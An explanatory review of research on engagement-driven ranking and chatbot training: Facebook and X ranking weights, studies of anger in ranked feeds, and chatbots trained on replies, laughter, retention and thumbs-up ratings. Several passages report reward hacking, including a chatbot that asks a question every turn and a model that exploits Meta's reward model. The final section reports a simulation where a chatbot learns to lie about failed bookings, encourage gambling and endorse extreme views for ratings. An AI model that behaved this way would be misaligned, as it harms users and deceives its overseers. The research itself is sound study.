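Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for implying that Facebook had chosen to promote anger, when all five new reactions had the same weight. The criticism is fair about the engineers' intentions, but equal weights can still have unequal effects if one reaction is more common on worse posts, and Facebook's own researchers found that "angry" was. Techdirt also wrote that Facebook cut only the weight of "angry" in 2018. By Merrill and Oremus's account it cut the weight of every reaction, and an internal note from December 2019 confirms that the weights were still equal.

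Reason (2021) argued that because people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", "love" had about 25 times as much influence on the feed overall. But a total over all posts is a poor guide to what happened to a post that drew mostly angry reactions. Each of those reactions counted as much as a "love" reaction on a family photograph.

Facebook disputed that MSI was a "sea change", because its ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. The company also said it had tested several versions before the launch. The dates partly support Facebook's position, because reactions had counted as five likes since 2017. A before-and-after comparison around January 2018 can therefore at most measure the combined effect of the MSI changes, including the 30 points for comments, and cannot isolate the effect of the emoji weights. Zuckerberg objected more broadly that deliberately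 promoting anger would be illogical because Facebook's advertisers do not want their ads next to it. His argument concerns intent, but the weights could promote angry posts even if Facebook did not intend them to.

### Documents from 2025 and 2026

The internal study central to the BBC's 2026 report shares some sentences with the November 2018 memo, including a comparison of outrage to fast food, so it is not independent confirmation. The BBC also interviewed a former Meta engineer, who said senior management had told his team to allow more "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, because the company was losing to TikTok and its share price was down. If he is right, people again made the decisive choice. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain.

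Court cases have revealed many more documents, but the ones journalists have reported mostly concern young people and compulsive use. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025) describes a dispute over child safety and the company's exemptions for powerful users. In a trial that 29 American states brought in 2026, one exhibit was a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes other filings from that year, which contain proposals to study whether Facebook's features were addictive. Such documents bear on whether Meta wanted people to stay longer, but not on how it weighted their emotional reactions.

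The feed has also changed since Facebook designed MSI for conversations between friends. In a separate case in November 2025, a federal court found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. They mostly watched short videos that algorithms recommended.

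## Ranked timelines on Twitter and X

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from leaked documents. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in July 2023, has published its weights, and researchers have run experiments on its users without the company's cooperation. The weights and experiments show how a ranker, the software that scores and orders posts, can favour posts that make people angry, and how reading those posts affects people.

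### How X scores a post

Like Facebook, X scores each post by a weighted combination of predicted actions, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, a description of the code. A model called Phoenix makes the predictions. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75.

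X released the working weights of its newer system on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like still counted 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply now counted 5 and copying a post's link 20. Social Media Today also lists the negative weights: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, points out that one report therefore does not cancel 468 likes. According to the code, some weights are large because rare actions would not otherwise affect the score. So a reply may have a larger weight than a like partly because people reply less often.

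The table applies the August weights to two posts. The chances are invented, and all belong to the same reader.

| Action | Weight | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.3% → −0.129 |
| Score | | 0.057 | 0.191 |

The provocative post scores more than three times as much, although the reader is less likely to like it and more likely to reject it. If her chance of tapping "not interested" were 0.7% instead of 0.3%, the provocative post would score 0.019 and rank below the calm one. The formula has no term for anger, so the ranking depends on whether angry readers argue with a post or dismiss it.

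The gap widens when the author and the reader follow each other, because X then adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts. The provocative post would score 1.091, about five times the other post's 0.207.

X has changed the weights several times since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes a release from after 24 November 2026 that gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. X also labels posts that push people to reply, and according to its documentation, the ranker ignores predicted replies to them. Mick could not confirm that X had turned this rule on, because the final switch is not in the public code. With the label and the new weights, the provocative post would score −0.139. But the label is meant for posts that solicit replies, and an enraging post can get replies without soliciting them.

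As with Facebook's emoji weights, people chose these numbers, while the model learned which posts draw which reactions. The code alone cannot show what users see when the two are combined, so finding that out requires looking at their timelines. When X published an earlier version of the code, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned whether it would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's Grok AI model was unclear.

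### Engagement against the clock

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had chosen for each user and covered the screen so she could not read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed, which is what a chronological timeline would have shown her.

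The user then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, she judged which emotions its author expressed, reported which emotions she felt, and said whether she wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, she also judged whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group, and reported how it made her feel about her own side and the other one. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

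The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings varied within the chronological timelines. Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger (0.47 SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD) than those in the chronological timeline. Readers also felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger (0.27 SD), anxiety (0.12 SD), happiness (0.12 SD) and sadness (0.09 SD). Among political tweets, expressed anger was 0.75 SD higher and readers' anger was 0.37 SD higher.

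Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers keep users coming back. It did leave people happier, but it also left them angrier. Anger rose most among tweet authors' emotions, but the ranker did not simply favour high arousal, since their sadness rose almost as much as their anxiety.

Hostility towards the out-group rose by 0.24 SD. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranker increased the time people spent on the platform.

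These results are good evidence of amplification, because the comparison accounts for whom each user chose to follow. The language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with similar results, so the findings don't depend only on readers' judgements. However, the participants were crowdworkers who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured their timelines only once.

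A ranker might show people political posts they don't want because people argue with such posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. According to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学研究* (凤凰网, 2026), 715 American users let the researchers collect both of their X feeds and completed a survey of their values. X's algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values. According to Stanford University (2026), the ranker counts replies in particular as a sign of interest, so replying angrily to a post may bring the user more posts like it.

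The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats* quotes Epstein's summary: "The algorithm learns that you get outraged". 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) notes that the pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports only that replies may be driving the pattern. Confirming this would require comparing the feed with one whose ranker gave replies no weight. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since cut recommendations of ragebait, posts written to provoke anger, by an order of magnitude. If so, today's feed may differ considerably from the one in these studies.

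### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third timeline. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not. The ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets became her stated-preference timeline, with ties broken at random.

The timeline based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, anxiety and sadness and more happiness than the engagement timeline, both in the tweets and in their readers. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats and about as many aimed at Republicans. The two timelines did not differ detectably in how they made readers feel about either side. Asking people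 what they want can therefore reduce the anger they see while still showing them about as many attacks on the other side.

When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the timeline contained much less hostility and no more content from the reader's own side. They could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, far fewer than a platform could, and the engagement ranker had picked half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

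Another option is to ask users about their values instead of about individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people used the controls to build feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds.

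A real platform would also have to predict most of the answers, because it can survey people about only a tiny share of posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, and so explained only about 4% of the variation. Milli and colleagues ranked posts by the answers themselves, so a platform that ranked by predicted answers would probably achieve less.

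### Seven weeks on one feed

The worse feelings people have about the other party just after reading a tweet may not last a month. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

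Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The table compares people who made this switch with those who stayed on the chronological feed.

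| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

People who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and Independents appeared to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to be sure.

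The experiment found no detectable effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Switching the algorithm on changed a combined measure of polarization and partisanship by only −0.004 SD.

The ranker showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Any of these differences could have contributed to the change in opinions, so the change is not evidence that emotion persuaded anyone. Posts in the ranked feed had drawn about five times as many comments on average (722 against 145), but the study did not measure how many of those comments were angry or whether the participants felt angry.

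### How follows carry the effect forward

When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, people's opinions did not move back, and none of the political measures changed significantly. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers attribute this to people keeping the accounts they had found through the ranker. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The switchers were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they followed while using the ranked one.

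Gauthier and colleagues tested this by comparing the chronological feeds that each group would have seen after the experiment. The feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment, so the algorithm had changed a feed that it does not rank.

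Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else, for instance in how much control they want, and so react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits barely changed the results, but it could not account for traits the survey didn't measure.

Follows can also affect the data used to train later rankers. In the code that X published in August 2026, followed accounts supply one of the main pools of posts the ranker chooses from. The code cuts the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by a quarter, but leaves original posts from followed accounts at full score. It also exempts followed accounts' posts from 26 checks that could hide them. So if one version of the ranker leads a user to follow an activist, the next version is more likely to show the user that activist's posts, and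 the user's replies to them enter the log. No study has traced this path through X's training data. If follows do affect the data this way, the data depend on what earlier versions of the ranker did, and that kind of memory can stop retraining from settling.

For the same reason, a chronological timeline doesn't show what Twitter would be like without an algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker had already influenced whom their participants followed and what users had learned to write. The 0.24 SD difference in hostility therefore excludes any hostility the ranker had already added to both timelines.

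### The Meta election study and the reranking experiment

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Cunningham and colleagues report that over the next three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The political content of their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

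The Meta study's result is compatible with the X experiment. The Meta study tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, and doing so didn't change political opinions on X either. If Facebook users also kept following the accounts that the ranker had led them to, they would still have seen much of the same material.

Meta's ranker also used measures of quality as well as engagement, and users lost both when they switched to the chronological feed. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Losing the quality measures may have offset any benefit from less engagement ranking. Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero that same autumn. Changing some users' feeds does not change what everyone else posts, so the study could not measure any effect the ranker had by influencing authors.

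Piccardi and colleagues ran a more targeted experiment, published in *Science* in 2025. They left people on X's ranked feed and used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarization. Hostile posts can therefore change how people feel about the other party, even though switching on X's whole algorithm had no detectable effect on those feelings.

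The two results are compatible, because the algorithm changes more than the amount of hostility in the feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42% of the feed to 52%. A feed with more insults and more entertainment may leave people's view of the other party roughly unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues isolated the effect of the hostile posts, but they chose which posts to move, so their result is evidence about how readers respond to hostility and doesn't explain why a ranker would favour it.

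### The people who write the posts

People who post on X also learn from reactions. Brady and colleagues studied this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that likes and reposts can reinforce outrage, leading users to express more of it later. A ranker could strengthen this effect by showing an angry post to more people, which brings more likes and encourages the author to write another. Angry posts would then become more common even if the ranker's weights and predictions stayed the same, and readers of the chronological feed would see more of them too.

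Some users post ragebait, which is content meant to provoke anger. Qi and colleagues studied ragebait in Japanese-language posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. They had a language model label a sample, trained smaller classifiers on those labels, and applied the classifiers to 17.4 million posts. The classifiers labeled 6.4% as ragebait, mostly about subjects such as party politics, vaccines, discrimination and personal conflicts.

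That share is probably too high, because the language model had labelled only 4.1% of a random sample as ragebait. People also find the category hard to judge. Two human raters agreed with each other on 78.5% of posts, and each agreed with the language model on about 75%.

After adjusting for the number of followers, Qi and colleagues found that ragebait collected likes about as fast as other posts did, reposts slightly faster, and replies and quotes considerably faster. The advantage in replies mattered for ranking because the weights that Twitter published during this period made a predicted reply worth 27 times as much as a predicted like.

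Anger appeared in 27% of replies to ragebait and 4% of replies to other posts. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers defined ragebait partly as posts likely to anger people. The speed of the replies is more informative because it was not part of the definition. The ranker may have contributed by showing ragebait to more people, but a larger audience would normally bring more likes too, and the number of likes barely differed. This suggests that readers were more inclined to reply to ragebait, regardless of how the posts were ranked.

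### Exploration in X's code

Twitter's engagement ranker amplified anger. Its weights are enough to explain this, because replies raised a post's score substantially and provocative posts draw replies. None of these experiments tested whether a ranker came to favour posts that provoke emotion because emotional reactions were better data to learn from.

A ranker that showed only posts with high predicted scores would learn little about new authors, so X's code includes a component that tries out some new posts from small accounts at around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an optional method, switched off in the August release, for choosing these posts. The method estimates a range of plausible like rates for each post, draws one value at random from each range, and tries the post with the highest draw. A post that few people have seen has a wide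 range because little is known about it, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

This is a deliberate search for information, but engineers wrote it by hand to find posts that people will like. Ragebait had almost no advantage in likes in the Japanese data. If X ran the same search on reply rates, provocative posts would win more of the trials, and the platform would be collecting data by making people angry.

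## Chatbots trained on replies, laughter and mood

Unlike X's ranker, which can only choose among posts that people have written, a chatbot writes its own messages, so training it on people's reactions can change what it says. Between 2019 and 2023, three teams trained chatbots on whether users replied, laughed, sounded happy or kept talking. These chatbots had between 77 million and 6 billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026, but the experiments can still show whether the choice of signal determines which emotion a chatbot provokes.

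### Rewards taken from conversation

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out to build a chatbot that would try to produce positive reactions in the people it talked to. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 exchanges (a user's message paired with the chatbot's answer) and trained new chatbots on them. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46,061 exchanges. The table gives four of the rewards they calculated from the text.

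| Reward | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|
| User sentiment | A model predicts which of 64 emojis fit the user's message, and happier emojis score higher |
| User laughter | The number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's message |
| Conversation length | The number of turns, with most of the credit going to the last messages |
| Questions | 0.5 if the chatbot's message contains a question word, and 0.5 if it contains a question mark |

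In 2020 the researchers compared about 30 such measures with users' votes on individual messages. Sentiment and laughter were higher after upvoted messages, but conversation length was not, so they left it out of their combined reward.

The researchers trained the new chatbots offline, using only stored conversations, so they could check the chatbots before anyone else talked to them. First they removed profanity and unusable messages, which left 45,179 exchanges. This helped keep the chatbots from learning to swear, but it probably also removed some of the angriest reactions, from which a chatbot might have learned either to provoke people or to avoid provoking them.

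### How a chatbot exploited the question reward

The chatbots learned by Q-learning, which treated each possible next word as an action and estimated its value. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, some estimates are far too high by chance, and the learner tends to pick those words. Trying them on people would soon correct the errors, but an offline learner can't do that, so it keeps overvaluing words it has hardly any data about.

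The reward for asking questions was especially easy to exploit, because a chatbot can earn it whatever the user does. One unconstrained chatbot asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always wrote the longest message allowed.

To prevent this, the researchers trained other chatbots to maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from ordinary language:

E[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

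Here q is the new chatbot, p is the pretrained language model it started from, E[r] is the average reward, and a larger c gives the reward less weight. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the pretrained model's. In the simplest case, where each reply earns its own reward r, the best chatbot multiplies the pretrained probability of each reply by e^(r/c) and rescales them so they add up to one.

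Suppose the pretrained model asks a question in 20% of its replies, a question earns 1, any other reply earns 0, and c is 2, as in the 2020 study. Training then raises the share of questions to 29%. A garbled question that the pretrained model would write once in a million replies would still appear less than twice in a million. The penalty would also limit insults. If the pretrained model insults people once in 1,000 replies, an insult would have to earn about 14 more than any other reply for the chatbot to insult people half the time.

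Eighty crowdworkers then talked to several chatbots each, for at least six turns, and rated them from 1 to 7. For quality, the unconstrained chatbot averaged 1.30, the best constrained one 2.23, and the pretrained model, which had none of this training, 2.65. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the constrained chatbot's conversation was rated clearly less varied than the pretrained model's (2.65 against 4.05). Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the trained chatbots had narrowed their conversation to the few kinds that had earned high rewards.

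### Laughter and warmth

The constrained chatbots drew more positive sentiment and more laughter from new users than the pretrained model did. Since the pretrained model is the same system before this training, the difference is evidence that the chatbots learned to evoke emotion.

Chatbots trained only on laughter became much more supportive and cheerful than the others. The researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "you're not alone", "keep it up" and "glad". They chose the phrases after noticing the change, so the counts illustrate it but are not an independent test of it. In the 2019 experiment, all the chatbots trained on users' positive reactions had also become more supportive and cheerful, although Jaques and colleagues found that these chatbots hardly ever made anyone laugh. With so few examples of laughter, a chatbot could perhaps learn that friendly conversations sometimes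 contain "haha", but not how to tell a joke.

The laughter reward only counted letters, so a scornful "haha" would have earned as much as a delighted one. The chatbot learned to be warm because warm messages apparently drew more laughter in the stored conversations. With the same reward, it might have learned to mock people if the original users had enjoyed trading insults.

The 2020 study also tried laughter and conversation length, each as the only reward, starting from a different pretrained model. Raters gave the chatbot trained on laughter 3.20 for empathy and the one trained on length 2.48. The laughter chatbot scored lower on overall quality, at 1.96 against 2.20, and both scored well below the pretrained model's 3.11. Each average comes from 45 ratings and has a margin of error of up to about half a point, so neither difference between the two trained chatbots is reliable.

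### Replies compared with joy

Pang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying every signal to the same chatbot and the same log. The log held 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online, and about as many from its users, sent from August 2022 to January 2023.

For each signal, the researchers labelled BlenderBot's messages good or bad according to what the user did next. Under the "replied" signal, a message was good if the user answered it at all. Under "long reply", the answer had to have at least 20 words. Under "joy", it needed at least five words, and emotion-recognition software had to classify it as joyful. The researchers left BlenderBot unchanged and trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and BlenderBot's message. To produce a new reply, BlenderBot drafted 20 candidates, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring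 one.

The researchers tested each version on 200 stored conversations. The language model GPT-3.5 judged whether each new reply was controversial, unfriendly or seeking information. Crowdworkers compared each new reply with BlenderBot's usual one. The last column of the table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Signal | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information | Preference margin |
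|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17% | 9% | 32.5% | |
| User replied | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1 |
| Long reply | 17% | 12.5% | 46% | +12 |
| Positive sentiment | 9.5% | 6% | 41% | +6.5 |
| Joy | 8.5% | 6% | 49% | +9.5 |

Selecting for any reply made BlenderBot more controversial, while selecting for joy halved its share of controversial replies. Every signal also increased the number of questions it asked, since a question is an easy way to get an answer. The question reward had the same effect, but it rewarded questions directly.

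Pang and colleagues conjecture that the "replied" signal favoured controversial messages because such messages provoke the user into responding one more time. They did not test this, and nobody sent the selected replies to users, so there is no record of whether people answered them more often, or angrily. Another possible explanation is that talkative users raised controversial subjects themselves. BlenderBot's messages on those subjects would then have drawn many replies without provoking anyone, and the classifier could have scored controversial messages highly even though they did not cause the replies.

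### Why raters liked the reward for long replies

Crowdworkers preferred the version trained on the signal for long replies by the largest margin, 12 points, even though it produced more unfriendly messages than the baseline. They had been told that a good response is "sensible, engaging, and friendly", but they were comparing whole replies, so a more interesting reply could win despite its tone. A company that judged the versions only by human preference would therefore have picked the one trained on long replies over the one trained on joy.

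That choice would rest on weak evidence, because the 2.5-point lead of long replies over joy amounts to five comparisons out of 200. When the researchers dropped the new replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the margin rose to 15.9 points for long replies and 16.8 for joy. Joy was now ahead, but the difference was again too small to show which signal people prefer.

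Choosing replies for joy also has drawbacks. GPT-3.5 labelled 22.5% of the replies chosen this way insincere, against 20% at baseline, though a difference that small could be chance. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may keep people from discussing serious matters, such as a bad day or their indignation at an injustice. A user who needs to talk about something sad will rarely answer joyfully, even if the chatbot replies well.

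### How firm are the differences?

The rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is only 15 more replies out of 200. By a rough calculation that treats the two sets as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the rise in unfriendly replies, from 9% to 12.5%, about 26% of the time. The "replied" signal led to 49 controversial replies and the joy signal to 17, a gap that chance would almost never produce. So the experiment is good evidence that the two signals select different behaviour, but weaker evidence that selecting for replies makes a chatbot more provocative than it was before.

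The results are somewhat uncertain because GPT-3.5 labelled the replies. Its labels matched the researchers' on more than 90% of the replies they checked, but they checked only about 50 for each trait. Errors that were equally common for every signal would mostly have made the differences between signals look smaller. But if GPT-3.5 rated a certain style more harshly, and one signal happened to favour that style, the errors could have created a false difference.

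The experiment also covers only one step of a conversation. The researchers tried to predict how many more messages a user would send and how many words those would contain, but the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, so they dropped both signals. As a result, a message that drew one furious reply and ended the conversation counted as a success under the "replied" signal.

Pang and colleagues did not put the new versions online or train on the reactions to them. They suggest that doing so could correct excesses, such as too many questions, because users would stop responding well. But if controversial replies drew more answers, retraining could reinforce those replies, as it can in a feed.

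### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did measure how users behaved afterward. They worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their method resembled Pang and colleagues'. The chatbot drafted four replies, and a small reward model trained on logged conversations picked one.

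The simplest label treats the last message before a user leaves as a failure and every earlier message as a success. Jaques and colleagues' length reward did almost the opposite, giving the most credit to messages near the end. Irvine and colleagues got longer conversations when they treated the last two messages as failures, but counting more than two did not help. A second label treated a message as a failure if the user pressed Chai's retry button, which asks for a different answer.

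The researchers randomly assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the group with no reward model. Retention is the share of new users still using the chatbot on day 30.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
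| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some messages keep people talking without making them want to come back, as an argument might. The researchers did not measure the messages' tone, so the longer conversations could have been funnier, more affectionate or more hostile.

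Chai Research, the company behind the app, says retention is its main metric but uses conversation length as a substitute, because measuring retention takes a month and may expose users to a bad chatbot. A company that chose a model from this table by conversation length would pick the one with the least effect on retention.

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each answer by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Users gave the top mark, four stars, to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. The paper has an "X" in place of some figures, but its main comparisons are complete.

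The study also allows a rough estimate of how much the extra data from longer conversations helps. Each chatbot message adds one example to the reward model's training data, and Irvine and colleagues found that ten times as many examples increased the gain in conversation length by 11.4 percentage points. If conversations became 23.6% longer and nothing else changed, the training data would grow by the same proportion, which would add about one percentage point to the next reward model's gain. The direct benefit of keeping people talking would be more than 20 times as large. If a companion chatbot came to provoke its users, engagement would therefore be a far more likely explanation than the extra data.

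### Implicit feedback in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods also use what a reply says, which makes a large difference when users are unhappy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request with some feedback on what had gone wrong, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, these retries made up 83% of messages. A long conversation may therefore mean that the assistant keeps failing, and a reward for replies would count each correction as a success.

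The method in that paper has the model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback. It discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and trains the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the original answers. An angry correction then counts against the answer that caused it. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they do not show how users would respond to the retrained model.

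Companion apps still train for engagement. In *Applied Research*, Chai Research judges its progress by engagement and revenue, and lists methods that include rejection sampling, which means drafting several replies and keeping the best. The fullest public account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta trained each new version partly on conversations with earlier ones, then compared it with the current version in a week-long test on users. Seven of the eight versions it released this way increased engagement, and the largest increase in how much active users used the characters was 19.4%.

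This process includes the repeated deployment that the earlier experiments lacked, and the weekly tests serve as an outer loop. But the model's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and picked the more engaging one. Meta did not reward the model directly for getting replies. It also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with an emoji. It used two of these, which predicted continuing and a thumbs-up, only to help select example responses for training.

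Nie and colleagues considered such predictions unsafe as direct rewards for several reasons. The predictors relied too heavily on the user's earlier mood, so a response could score well because the user was already happy. This kind of mistake might explain Pang and colleagues' controversial replies. The ratio of good to bad reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could base its score on the type of conversation instead of the quality of the response. Users also often gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when flattery is common.

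Even training on the annotators' preferences could go wrong. The reward model trained on public conversations rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in the live test active users used the characters 2.9% less. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep that rate below 65%.

Across the 15 versions, the share of the chatbot's responses that a language model judged positive in sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, so optimising for engagement did not make these characters more negative overall. This measures the chatbot's tone, not its users' feelings. The annotators may also have preferred cheerful responses, so the rise cannot show the effect of rewarding replies alone.

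One of Meta's tests bears on the value of training a chatbot on data it helped produce. The team trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, active users used the first copy 10.6% more. Prompts from newer conversations were therefore more useful for training, but the test did not vary how emotional the conversations were, and engineers, not the chatbot, chose which ones to train on.

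## Language models trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

When a chatbot is trained to get more replies, a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. Thumbs-up ratings distinguish between the two, so training on them should discourage a chatbot from making users angry with it. But users can be pleased with a chatbot that makes them angrier at someone else. If a user writes that a colleague humiliated her, and the chatbot answers that she has every right to be furious, she may press thumbs-up because it took her side.

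Thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Companies get these ratings for free, and each one comes from the person in the conversation. A model usually has no information about individual paid annotators, so it can only learn what pleases them on average. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about her, so a model trained on users' ratings can learn what pleases people like her.

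### A simulated cycle of ratings and retraining

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a company that repeatedly retrains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both before the next round.

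The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to give replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to give replies like the thumbs-down ones. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same message, so it suits a company whose users see one answer at a time.

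Language models also played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting situations, and a smaller model took the user's point of view and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. From a batch of 160 conversations, the ten rated highest became thumbs-up examples and the ten rated lowest became thumbs-down examples. The researchers converted ratings this way because the simulated users were bad at following an instruction to give a thumbs-up only occasionally.

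| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that a booking failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Having tried something risky and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
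| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

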